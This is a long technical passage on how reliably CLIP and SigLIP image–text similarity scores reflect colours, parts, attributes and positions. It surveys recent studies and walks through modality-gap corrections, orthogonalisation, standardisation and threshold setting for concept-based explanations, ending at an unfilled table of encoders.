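Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, generated 440,000 images of a single shape on a plain background and used CLIP to complete the sentence "The color of the object is". When the shape and background both had a hue, CLIP gave the right colour 83% of the time. When the shape was white, grey or black and the background had a hue, CLIP was right less than 0.2% of the time and nearly always gave the background's colour.

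CLIP was right 74% of the time when neither the shape nor the background had a hue, so the words "white", "grey" and "black" do have usable vectors. But a hue elsewhere in the picture outweighs them. A phrase like "black-tipped tail" may therefore match badly with a photograph of a kit fox against orange sand.

Text in an image can also mislead CLIP. When Arias and colleagues printed colour words in ink of a different colour on a white background, CLIP chose the colour named by the word 81% of the time and the colour of the ink 17% of the time.

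Massiceti and colleagues compared colour with material directly. Three annotators gave each of 208 objects a colour and a material, which produced phrases such as "yellow mug" and "plastic cup". Across the 25 models, accuracy was 7.1 percentage points higher with the colour phrases. The average matching scores, here cosines multiplied by 100, show where the difference arises:

| Phrase | Average score |
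|---|---|
| object name | 24.07 |
| material + object name | 23.88 |
| colour + object name | 25.20 |
| colour + material + object name | 24.76 |

Adding a true colour raised the score, while adding a true material lowered it slightly. The captions that Massiceti and colleagues examined mention colours about four times as often as materials, so the models had fewer examples from which to learn what "plastic" or "leather" looks like. Some of the accuracy gap could also come from the objects themselves, since the word "plastic" does little to distinguish them if most of them are plastic.

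Shape words give mixed results. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, tested OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large public reproduction of CLIP, on pictures of single objects. It was right 98% of the time about shape, 96% about natural colour, 82% about size and 64% about material or texture. The number of possible answers evidently varied between tests, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

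In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used heat maps, which mark the image regions that contribute most to a matching score. For 50 computer-generated scenes of simple solids, they compared the map for a word such as "red" or "rubber" with the true outlines of the red or rubber objects. The average similarity was 0.67 for colour, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for position. The measure is indirect because the maps depend on the heat-map method as well as on CLIP, but the results agree with the other tests that colour is the most reliable attribute and material a weaker one.

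### Parts

Explanations often need parts, because "large ears" explains better than "animal" why a photograph shows a kit fox. In *Real Classification by Description*, Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024) tested descriptions of parts on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They had the language model GPT-4 write and check descriptions of each species' parts. For each true description, such as "A bird with red wings", they added five false ones, which might give the wings as green or purple. Guessing would be right one time in six, or 0.166.

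CLIP averaged 0.33. On the same collection, it chose the right species out of 200 with 63% accuracy, so it was much better at naming a bird than at describing it. It averaged 0.38 for the colours of parts and 0.23 for their shapes, with 0.10 for wing shape and 0.02 for head shape. The 98% that Fathi and colleagues reported for shape is probably so much higher because "round table" is a common description of a whole object, while few captions mention the shape of a bird's head.

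The descriptions apply to a species, and nobody checked them against each photograph, so some of the answers marked as true may not have been visible. This probably isn't the main problem, because GPT-4 with image input averaged 0.72 on colours, 0.81 on shapes and 0.74 on sizes, although it could have recognised the species and recalled the description.

A second experiment by Baron and colleagues shows how misleading a description can be when it contains the class name. CLIP ViT-L/14 reached 62.6% accuracy on CUB with the species name alone and 64.0% with the name and a full description. Accuracy fell to 19.8% when "bird" replaced the name. Shorter phrases that each described one feature, which are closer to the entries in a concept vocabulary, gave 63.7% with the name and 3.6% without it. Food dishes were an exception, with 65.0% accuracy for full descriptions without names, presumably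 because these descriptions list ingredients, which are objects.

### Parts that are missing from the picture

Those tests measure which description fits best, but an explanation also has to be right about whether a part is visible at all. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by comparing pictures of the same class with and without a part.

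Each comparison uses two classes and a concept that belongs only to the first, such as tiger cats, gondolas and "tail". The researchers randomly drew groups of images showing tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas. They averaged the matching score for "tail" in each group and repeated the draw ten times. They used ten triplets from ImageNet, ten from CUB and nine from MonuMAI, a collection of 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles. The first group should score clearly above the other two if CLIP's score depends on the visible tail, while the two groups of cats should score about the same if it depends on the class.

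| Dataset | First class, part visible | First class, part absent | Second class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonuMAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The scores are again cosines multiplied by 100. On ImageNet, the average score is 0.17 higher when the part is visible and 4.36 higher when the image belongs to the right class. On CUB, birds without the part score slightly higher than birds with it. The differences between the two same-class groups are much smaller than the spread within each group, about 1.4 to 2.5.

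The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the part had the higher score. A score unrelated to the part would fail half the time, so 0.50 is chance level and 0.40 is slightly better. The experiment sets no score above which a part counts as reported, so these rates do not mean that CLIP wrongly reports a part in 40 to 50% of pictures.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also tested single images, using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random picture with the part scores higher than a random picture of the same class without it. Chance is 0.5, and the AUC was 0.550 on MonuMAI, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.485 on CUB. Their proposed remedy gives more weight to the attention heads that respond to the part's location, and it raised the AUCs to between 0.533 and 0.596.

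The design controls for class, which most tests of concept scores do not. It gives good reason to doubt that a high score for "tail" means a tail is visible when the picture obviously shows a cat, but it doesn't establish that the image encoder fails to detect the tail. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that pictures without the part are more often close-ups, which tend to score higher for other reasons, so a real effect of the part could be hidden. On CUB, an automatic detector supplied the part labels, and each tail it missed put a bird with a tail into the group without tails. Some MonuMAI concepts, such as "serliana" (a three-part window with an arched centre), are so rare that the word may have a poor vector. The second class can't show what raised the scores in the first, since a gondola differs from a cat in so many ways. The study covers only CLIP, so its numbers can't be assumed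 to hold for SigLIP.

### Which attribute belongs to which object

*When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP could identify the colour of one object when photographs of two fruits or vegetables were placed side by side. For a lemon beside an eggplant, CLIP compared the picture with the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" completed with each of five colours, and "purple" matched best. Over 494 such pictures, CLIP gave the right colour 1.1% of the time and the other object's colour 93.2% of the time. With a single object in the picture, it was right 92.9% of the time.

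They call this concept association bias. In their explanation, the word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour, which leaves the eggplant without a matching word. Since "purple" goes with eggplants, "purple lemon" covers more of the picture than "yellow lemon". If so, the bias should vanish when the colours are unusual, because "lemon" does not account for a red lemon's colour. With recoloured fruit, CLIP gave the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time, so it detected which colours were present but not which object had which.

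The ideal score under the training loss would not show this bias, since people hardly ever write "purple lemon" about a lemon beside an eggplant. But a random batch of captions will seldom contain both "yellow lemon" and "purple lemon", so training rarely penalises a model for confusing them. Yamada and colleagues also found the bias in ordinary photographs, where about half of the 100 mistakes they sampled from colour questions fitted the pattern.

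The 2026 test by Fathi and colleagues extends this to other attributes with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, using phrases such as "a red strawberry and another object":

| Attribute | One object, right | Two objects, right | Two objects, the other object's attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colour | 95.8% | 11.2% | 86.7% |
| Unnatural colour | 100% | 61.9% | 36.1% |
| Part | 35.6% | 9.5% | 60.2% |
| Material or texture | 64.4% | 25.9% | 44.5% |
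| Shape | 98.0% | 38.2% | 61.9% |
| Size | 82.0% | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| Temperature | 77.0% | 25.8% | 74.2% |

Natural colour has the largest drop, from 96% to 11%, and shape falls from 98% to 38%. For shape, size and temperature, the last two columns add up to 100%, so the model was in effect choosing between two answers and did worse than chance. The only encouraging row is unnatural colours, where the model chose the right answer more often than the wrong one. But the pictures and prompts differ from those of Yamada and colleagues, so this may not reflect an improvement in the model.

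False phrases can also score well when the picture has only one relevant object. Zhao and colleagues tested 60 photographs with phrases that joined a fitting word to a second word that did or did not fit, such as "young horse" and "white horse" for a picture without a white horse. The phrase with the false word usually scored a little below the plain noun but well above the false word alone. The heat map for a phrase was very close to the sum of the maps for its two words. A high score for "white horse" may therefore come almost entirely from "horse".

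Word order has a similarly weak effect. Winoground tests this with pairs of images whose two captions use the same words in a different order. Yamada and colleagues report that CLIP matched both pairs correctly 7% of the time, while guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. A model does worse than guessing if it tends to prefer the same caption for both images.

More recent encoders do better, but the problem remains. In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) generated more than 175,000 test images and compared 20 models from the CLIP and SigLIP families. One test swaps the colours or positions in a caption. A harder test also allows repetition, so the false captions for "a red cube and a blue sphere" include "a red cube and a red cube". This gives 15 false captions for two coloured objects and 728 for three. SigLIP models outperformed CLIP models, but both families failed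 often, especially when false captions repeated objects or colours. Realistic backgrounds made it harder to match colours to objects but easier to match positions. *No Hard Negatives Required* reports an average of 66.8% for SigLIP ViT-B/16 over six scores for replaced or swapped attributes.

### Sizes, positions, counts and negations

Size words usually need a comparison, since a cube is small only beside a larger one. Zhao and colleagues found that the heat maps for "small cube" and "cube" were nearly the same. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) uses sets of two images and two captions, and a model passes a set only if it gets all the matches right. Guessing would pass 16.7% of the sets, but a base CLIP model passed 0.5% each for size and material, 1.2% for colour and 3.5% for quantity.

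In the paper's next test, matching separate pieces of the caption with crops from a grid over each image raised the pass rate for colour from 1.2% to as much as 57.4%. This suggests that the encoders can recognise an object's colour when the other object is not in the crop. The pass rate reached only 6.5% for size and 7.8% for material. It fell for quantity, as one would expect, because a single crop may not contain all the objects to be counted.

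CLIP matches position badly, partly because its text encoder loses spatial information before any comparison with an image. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how much of a caption's wording survives in the final text vector. For single sentences, CLIP's text encoder kept 98% of the signal for colour but only 52% for spatial relations such as "left of the tree".

The image encoder keeps more information about objects' relative positions than the matching score reflects. *Readout Blindness* (2026) locates two named objects in the encoder's features and checks whether their relative position agrees with the label. On photographs of household objects, this method failed 147 times with CLIP ViT-B/16 and 36 times with SigLIP 2 So400m. The improvement is in locating objects, so it doesn't help a user who scores the phrase "the mug is left of the plate" against the whole picture.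 The So400m model is also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SigLIP 2's training.

Phrases such as "no tail" are a poor choice for related reasons. Captions seldom mention what a picture lacks. If a phrase scores roughly as the sum of its words, "a fox with no tail" should also score well on foxes with tails, since both "fox" and "tail" fit. A low score for "tail" isn't reliable evidence that the tail is absent either, because captions often leave out visible parts. An explanation that depends on something being absent needs evidence other than the matching score, such as an object detector's output or a person's inspection.

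### Wording and pruning a vocabulary

The first concepts to remove are those that repeat all or part of the target model's label. If the label is "kit fox", then "kit fox", "kit" and "fox" will score highly and explain nothing. Sammani and colleagues remove each class name, the words in it, its parent categories, its synonyms and other species of the same kind. For "tiger shark", they drop "tiger", "shark", "fish" and "animal". The results of Baron and colleagues are a reason to apply the same rule within longer phrases, because "the large ears of a kit fox" would get most of its score from "kit fox".

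Phrases work best when each makes a single claim. "Red" and "scarf" are easier to interpret as two entries than as "red scarf", as long as the explanation doesn't recombine them. If it matters whether the scarf itself is red, the user can crop the picture to the scarf before scoring "red". Cropping also reduces the risk that a colourful background hides a white or black object. A tool that locates objects is better for counts, positions and relative sizes.

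Phrases that name parts should be tested before they go on the list. Following the design of Kazmierczak and colleagues, the test compares pictures of one class with and without the part, with close-ups balanced between the two groups. A phrase is dropped if the two groups get similar scores. The pictures come from one class because almost any tail-related phrase would look good if foxes with visible tails were compared with boats.

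Words with two meanings need a separate check. Sammani and colleagues found that their system linked the bird class "drake" to "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associated the word with the musician. It also linked the parrot class "african grey" to "ethiopian" and "tanzania" because of "african", and to "purple" and "blue" because of "grey". They used a text encoder other than CLIP's but report that CLIP-based systems have the same problem. The wrong associations contributed only about 0.01% of the prediction score, so they did little harm to accuracy, but they would still appear in the explanation. A user can find such words by listing the vocabulary entries closest to each phrase in the text encoder's space. If the entries closest to "drake" are singers, "male duck" is a better entry.

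In four classifiers that Sammani and colleagues tested, using 20,000 common English words as the concept list gave accuracy 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher than using concepts written by a language model. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the words describe the pictures correctly, and a long list gives a classifier more scores to use even when some words are wrong. The ambiguous associations were much less severe with a list written for ImageNet. For an explanation that people will read, a shorter list that someone has checked for double meanings is probably worth the lost accuracy.

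## Turning a phrase into a vector and a similarity into a score

An explanation needs a score for each phrase in the pruned vocabulary on each picture. The usual procedure is to write prompts for each phrase, average their embeddings, correct for the modality gap, separate overlapping concepts, standardise the scores and set a threshold. Every step after averaging is optional and can make the scores worse. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses most of these steps to explain classifiers. It finds pictures that match a concept, hides the matching region and measures how much the classifier's output changes.

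### Prompts and their average

The prompt has to suit the pictures, so for photographs of faces Tokas and colleagues turned "blond hair" into "a person with blond hair" before adding a frame such as "a photo of" or "an image of". The choice of frame made little difference when they compared their explanations with reference values from separately labelled regions. On faces, the rank correlation was between 0.605 and 0.634 for three single frames and 0.615 for the average of all three. On everyday scenes, the average did best, but only with 0.315 against 0.311 for the next best, so averaging is mainly a precaution against one badly chosen frame.

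A frame can also add its own content. "A person with a tail" will match pictures of people, so a vocabulary for animals should not use a frame written for faces.

The averaged vector needs rescaling to length 1. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.8 have an average of length 0.95, and two with a cosine of 0.6 have an average of length 0.89. Without rescaling, a phrase whose prompt vectors differ more would get lower scores on every picture, for reasons unrelated to what the picture shows.

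### One cut-off or many

It helps to know which raw scores are comparable before correcting any of them. The sigmoid loss, as noted earlier, needs one cut-off between true and false pairs, and Bangachev and colleagues give the exact condition. With a learned scale and bias, the loss can approach zero if there is a cut-off $r$ and a margin $m > 0$ such that

$$\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i \ge r + m \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j \le r - m \ \text{ for all } i \ne j$$

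Conversely, any arrangement that training approaches as the loss goes to zero has this form, except that the margin may shrink to zero. If the softmax is over rows only, each picture has its own $r_i$ in place of $r$.

CLIP's symmetric loss also compares the pictures for each caption. Its condition keeps a separate cut-off for each pair but is stricter about the false ones:

$$\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i \ge r_i + m, \qquad \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j \le \min(r_i, r_j) - m$$

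For CLIP, a false pair must have a lower cosine than both the picture's true pair and the caption's true pair. In the earlier example with two foxes and a boat, the boat and its caption had a cosine of 0.6, and so did the kit fox photograph and the red fox's caption. This false fox pair is below both true fox pairs, which have cosines of 0.8 and 0.7, so CLIP's loss approaches zero as the scale grows. SigLIP's loss can't, because SigLIP uses a single cut-off for all pairs, and no cut-off can separate the true boat pair from the false fox pair when both have a cosine of 0.6.

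CLIP's training therefore supports ranking phrases for one picture and ranking pictures for one phrase. It gives much less support for applying a single cutoff to all pictures and phrases, such as counting anything with a similarity above 0.25 as present.

Bangachev and colleagues checked how nearly eight SigLIP models have a common cut-off, using the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and its thousand labels. Three of the models show the pattern:

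| SigLIP model | 95% of true pairs score above | 95% of false pairs score below | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 224 pixels | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Large, 256 pixels | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| So400m, 384 pixels | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.063 |

The two groups separate well once the outliers are removed, but the outliers matter for an explanation because each photograph has 999 wrong labels, and 5% of those is about 50. Even a cut-off that only 1% of false pairs exceed would leave about ten wrong labels per photograph. The midpoints also differ by a factor of two between models, so a cut-off chosen for one SigLIP model may not suit another.

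### Why images and texts lie apart

Across the eight models in the table, the average cosine between a photograph and its correct label ranges from 0.095 to 0.138, which is surprisingly small for a good match. The modality gap between image and text embeddings explains much of this.

A simple construction makes the geometry clear. Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024), in *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, studied the case in which the scale and bias are fixed and each vector has at least as many numbers as there are pairs. The best embeddings then take the form

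$$\mathbf{x}_i = \frac{(\mathbf{w}_i,\ \delta)}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}, \qquad \mathbf{y}_i = \frac{(\mathbf{w}_i,\ -\delta)}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j-\delta^2}{1+\delta^2}$$

The image and its caption share the content vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, which has length 1. They differ only in the last coordinate, which is $\delta$ for images and $-\delta$ for texts. A larger $\delta$ widens the gap between images and texts and lowers every cosine, but it leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. At $\delta = 1$, a perfect match has a cosine of 0.

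Real models have far more pairs than coordinates, and Bangachev and colleagues extended the construction to that case. They also proved a theorem about when a gap must appear. The theorem assumes at least $d+2$ pairs in $d$ dimensions, with a positive cosine for every true pair and a negative cosine for every false pair. Under these conditions, some direction $\mathbf{h}$ has a positive dot product with every image embedding and a negative one with all but at most $d$ of the text embeddings. With about a thousand dimensions and ten billion pairs, at most one caption in ten million is an exception.

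The proof starts from the negative of a caption's vector, $-\mathbf{y}_j$, which has a positive dot product with every picture except the caption's own. For any $d+1$ pictures, at least one caption belongs to none of them, so its negative vector has a positive dot product with all of them. By Helly's theorem on convex sets, some direction therefore has a positive dot product with every picture. This direction can be a positively weighted sum of at most $d$ image embeddings. Any caption that belongs to none of those pictures has a negative dot product with each of them, and therefore with their weighted sum.

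In all eight SigLIP models, a flat boundary perfectly separated the ImageNet images from the labels. The theorem does not fully explain this, because its condition fails. In the table above, the 95th percentile of false-pair cosines ranges from 0.015 to 0.049 across the models, so many false pairs have positive cosines. The averages fit the condition better, since the average false-pair cosine is slightly negative in every model.

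The theorem also doesn't mean that every good solution has a gap. The loss could still be very low if each picture coincided with its caption, but with so many pairs, some mismatched ones would have positive cosines and the theorem would not apply. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains why training ends with a gap instead. Before training, the image encoder puts all pictures in one tight cluster and the text encoder puts all texts in another, far away. The first steps of training with CLIP's loss push back the points nearest the other cluster, which flattens each cluster along the line between them. Once all images share one coordinate on that line and all texts share another, the pulls and pushes along it cancel. Training then aligns the content in the other directions, and the gap remains.

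This account depends on tight clusters at initialisation and on captions and pictures that match nearly one to one later in training. Others dispute the role of initialisation. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites experiments in which neither initialisation nor differences in the data accounted for CLIP's gap. Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to captions that leave out much of the picture.

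### Whether closing the gap helps

If the gap lies at right angles to all differences in content, as Chowers and colleagues predict, moving the text vectors towards the image vectors leaves every nearest neighbour the same. They proved that this also makes the results more stable. When an image lies far from two competing texts, a slight change in either text vector tilts the boundary between them enough to put the image on the other side. In their tests, closing the gap kept accuracy steady and made predictions less sensitive to random noise and to storing the vectors at lower precision. It also raised accuracy on reworded answers.

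Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, came to a less favourable conclusion. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image mean and the text mean. They tested four operations that researchers call "removing the gap" on three tasks: zero-shot classification, finding the caption for a picture or the picture for a caption, and searching a collection that mixes pictures and texts. The last two columns use ranking measures that run from 0 to 1.

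| Operation | Classification accuracy | Picture–caption search | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each mean's part along the gap direction | −2.1 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the whole coordinate along that direction | −2.1 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it, then rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each full mean, then rescale | +2.5 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

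Naming what is in a picture resembles classification, and collecting pictures for a concept resembles picture–caption search. Mixed search, where all four operations help, is rarely part of an explanation. Of the four, only subtracting the full means improves classification, and none improves picture–caption search. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also found a gain from centring, about two percentage points on average over six CLIP and SigLIP models, though it used reconstructed embeddings instead of the originals.

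The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they subtract different things. Chowers and colleagues first remove from the gap vector any part that lies along differences between the texts, so the shift cannot favour one text over another. Sharma and Saxena leave that part in, and it matters because class names in real models differ along the gap direction. Subtracting the images' average position along that direction changed 27% of predictions. Of all images, 7.8% went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. Whether a correction helps therefore depends on what it subtracts.

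### Four terms in every score

Write an image embedding as the mean of all image embeddings plus a content part, and do the same for a text embedding:

$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_I + \mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{y} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_T + \mathbf{v}$$

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_T + \boldsymbol{\mu}_I\cdot\mathbf{v} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_I\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_T$$

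Tokas and colleagues use this expansion to justify their correction. The first term compares the content of the picture with that of the phrase, which is what an explanation needs. The second term depends only on the picture, the third depends only on the phrase, and the fourth is the same for every pair.

Subtracting the text mean from the phrase leaves $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_I\cdot\mathbf{v}$. This removes $\mathbf{u}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_T$, which varies between pictures but, for a given picture, is the same for every phrase. The subtraction can therefore change the order of the pictures for one concept, but not the order of the concepts for one picture. Subtracting the image mean from the picture instead leaves $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_T$, which can reorder the concepts for one picture but not the pictures for one concept.

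Small invented vectors, left unnormalized to keep the arithmetic simple, show both effects. The first coordinate stands for ears, the second for sand and the third for the modality. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_I = (0, 4, 3)$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_T = (0, 2, -3)$. A close-up of a fox's head has the embedding $(2, 3, 3)$, and an image of a distant fox among dunes has $(1, 6, 3)$. The phrase "large ears" has $(1, 2, -3)$, and "desert" has $(0, 3, -3)$.

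| Scores | Close-up, "large ears" | Close-up, "desert" | Dunes, "large ears" | Dunes, "desert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Text mean subtracted | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Image mean subtracted | 0 | −3 | 5 | 6 |
| Both subtracted | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

In the raw scores, the dunes match "large ears" better than the close-up does, and the close-up matches "desert" better than "large ears". Subtracting the text mean corrects the first mistake, so the close-up now beats the dunes on "large ears" by 2 to 1, but the close-up still matches "desert" better than "large ears". Subtracting the image mean corrects the second mistake and leaves the first. The example works out so well because the means contain only an unwanted bias toward sand.

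Someone collecting pictures for a concept therefore needs to subtract the text mean, and someone choosing words for a picture needs to subtract the image mean. Tokas and colleagues collect pictures for concepts, so they subtract only the text mean, which they estimate from a large and varied set of words independent of their concepts. If most of these words were about foxes, the mean would contain whatever "fox" contributes, and subtracting it would remove that from every concept. An image mean taken from fox photographs would weaken "fox" in the same way. This may suit a user comparing one fox with another, but not one asking whether the picture shows a fox.

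Rescaling the phrase vectors to length 1 after subtracting the text mean can reorder the concepts for one picture, which the subtraction alone cannot do. Suppose the phrase "photo" has the embedding $(0.1, 2.1, -3)$. Subtracting the text mean leaves $(0.1, 0.1, 0)$, which scores 0.5 on the close-up, below the 2 for "large ears" and the 3 for "desert". Rescaling multiplies this short vector by about 7 and raises its score to 3.5. The other two phrases already have length 1 and keep their scores, so "photo" becomes the best description of the picture. Words close to the average of the vocabulary gain most from rescaling, and what remains of their vectors after the subtraction may be mostly noise. A user can avoid this by leaving out the rescaling or by dropping phrases whose vectors become very short.

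The large loss in the third row of Sharma and Saxena's comparison has a similar cause, because the rescaling divides each candidate by a different length. In picture–caption search, they recovered 95% of the lost performance by restoring part of that length information.

A correction can also favour some phrases over others. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, moved images and texts towards each other by a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap vector $\mathbf{g} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_I - \boldsymbol{\mu}_T$. Before rescaling, the only part of the score change that differs between classes is $-\alpha\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{y}_c$, so scores rise most for classes whose names lie furthest from the images. A small shift often improved accuracy, but at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the two means meet, predictions concentrated on a few classes. On ten datasets, the value of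 this term for each class had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the rise in the number of pictures assigned to that class. A user can test for this by counting how often each phrase ranks first before and after a correction. If a few phrases rank first for most of the pictures only after the correction, it is too strong.

After full centring, which subtracts both means, Sharma and Saxena could still tell images from texts in 21 of the 23 combinations, because the two clouds of points differ in shape as well as position. Tokas and colleagues found that the best choice of corrections depended on the encoder and the dataset, so no single choice is a safe default.

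### Separating overlapping concepts

The text encoder can give two different concepts similar vectors. "Bald" and "male" often go together in captions, so a man with a full head of hair may get a fairly high score for "bald". Tokas and colleagues reduce such overlap with Löwdin orthogonalisation, which replaces a set of vectors with perpendicular ones. Put the $k$ concept vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. Then

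$$S = V^{\top}V, \qquad V^{*} = V S^{-1/2}$$

The entries of $S$ are the dot products between the concept vectors, and multiplying by $S^{-1/2}$ makes the vectors perpendicular. Of all sets of perpendicular unit vectors, $V^{*}$ is the closest to the original set in total squared distance. The method treats all concepts alike, so their order doesn't matter. The more familiar Gram–Schmidt method does depend on the order, because it keeps the first vector as it is and makes each later one perpendicular to those before it.

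Take two concept vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6. The formula gives

$$\mathbf{v}_1^{*} = 1.19\,\mathbf{v}_1 - 0.40\,\mathbf{v}_2, \qquad \mathbf{v}_2^{*} = 1.19\,\mathbf{v}_2 - 0.40\,\mathbf{v}_1$$

If a picture scores 0.10 for "bald" and 0.20 for "male", the new scores are 0.04 and 0.20. The method removes most of the score for "bald" as if it came from "male". This is right for the man with hair but can be wrong for a bald man, whose score for "bald" also falls. The formula uses only the overlap between the phrases, so it cannot determine which phrase caused the score on a particular picture.

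Near-synonyms cause more trouble. If two phrases have a cosine of 0.95, as "dog" and "canine" might, the two weights become 2.59 and −1.88. Scores of 0.20 and 0.19 then become 0.16 and 0.12, because the method multiplies the difference between them by about 4.5, even though that difference was probably noise in the wording. Tokas and colleagues advise leaving such pairs out of the list, and users can easily find them beforehand by looking for large entries in $S$.

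The list can also be too long. A space with a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand perpendicular directions, so a vocabulary of 20,000 words has no exact solution, and $S$ has no inverse. Even below that limit, adding one phrase can change the vectors of all the others. Explanations that use different lists then give different scores for the same phrase on the same picture, so any threshold has to be set again.

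### Standardising over a dataset

Even with perpendicular vectors, a score of 0.12 may be high for one concept and ordinary for another. The common remedy is to compare each score with the scores that the same concept gets on a set of reference images:

$$z(\mathbf{x}, c) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v}_c - m_c}{s_c}$$

Here $m_c$ is the concept's average score over the set and $s_c$ is its standard deviation. A value of 2 means that the picture scores two standard deviations above the average for that concept. Because the average score is $\boldsymbol{\mu}_I\cdot\mathbf{v}_c$, subtracting it has the same effect as subtracting the image mean, if both are computed from the same images, so only one of the two is needed. Dividing by $s_c$ also gives concepts with a narrow range of scores the same weight as concepts with a wide range.

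The main weakness of standardised scores is that they depend on the reference images. In a thousand photographs taken inland, the one that looks most like a coast may get a $z$ of 3 for "lighthouse" although none of them shows one. If every photograph in the set shows a fox, the average $z$ for "fox" is 0, and about half of the photographs get a negative score even though the fox is plainly visible. When a phrase's similarity barely varies between pictures, dividing by $s_c$ enlarges small random differences until they look like strong matches. It helps to check $m_c$, $s_c$ and the highest-scoring pictures before trusting the result.

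To locate a concept, Tokas and colleagues divide an image into square patches, score each patch and keep those that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the image's mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of the patches pass. Roughly as many would pass if the concept were absent, so the rule can suggest where a concept is but can't be used to determine whether the image contains it.

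### Setting a threshold

To report that a concept is present, a user has to set a threshold on the score. The obvious threshold for SigLIP's sigmoid, 0.5, is far too strict for single words. Under the ideal score derived earlier, a model trained on batches of 32,768 pairs gives 0.5 only if the picture makes the text about 33,000 times as likely. In the earlier example, a photograph that shows a lighthouse makes the word "lighthouse" 50 times as likely, which gives a score of 0.0015.

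The learned values lead to the same conclusion. For one base-size model in the SigLIP family, Bangachev and colleagues report a scale of 117.8 and a bias with a magnitude of 12.9, so the output reaches 0.5 at a cosine of 0.11. In the base-size models they tested, the average cosine between a photograph and its correct ImageNet label was only about 0.10, so the typical correct label would score below 0.5.

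A better threshold comes from labelled images. The user takes a few hundred pictures, marks which ones show each concept, and computes the scores. The user then chooses a threshold using half of the pictures, for instance the lowest one at which nine out of ten reported concepts are actually present, and tests it on the other half. For parts such as "tail", all the pictures should come from one class, as in the earlier test for part names.

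Tokas and colleagues calibrated an object detector in this way to produce reference regions for their tests. They took 1,000 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around objects, tried 16 combinations of two thresholds, and kept the combination whose boxes overlapped best with the hand-drawn ones. Both thresholds came out at 0.30, which for one of them was the lowest value tried, so a lower one might have worked better. They also calibrated only on concepts that shared a name with a labelled class, then applied the thresholds to a list of 143 concepts. This saved much labelling, but thresholds that suit "dog" and "bicycle" may not suit a texture or a colour.

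A threshold can also fail when the concept becomes rarer, even if images with and without the concept score as they did before. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled photographs show large ears, and 90 of those score above the threshold, along with 45 of the other 900. Two thirds of the reports of large ears are correct. In a new collection where only 10 of 1,000 photographs show large ears, the same rates give 9 correct reports and about 50 wrong ones, so only 15% are correct. Most concepts in a large vocabulary are absent from most pictures, so the labelled images should contain each concept about as often as the pictures to be explained do.

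## Choosing an encoder: CLIP and SigLIP families and sizes compared

Changing the encoder means setting the corrections and thresholds again, so it is best to choose one early. CLIP and SigLIP each come in several sizes, and OpenCLIP adds public reproductions of CLIP. The table lists the main models and, for comparison, Meta's Perception Encoder (released in 2025) and Apple's small MobileCLIP-S2. Parameter counts cover only the image encoder. The accuracies are the developers' published zero-shot ImageNet figures; those for the first SigLIP come from the SigLIP 2 paper by Tschannen and colleagues.

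| Model | Parameters | Embedding length | Resolution | Patch | Training pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
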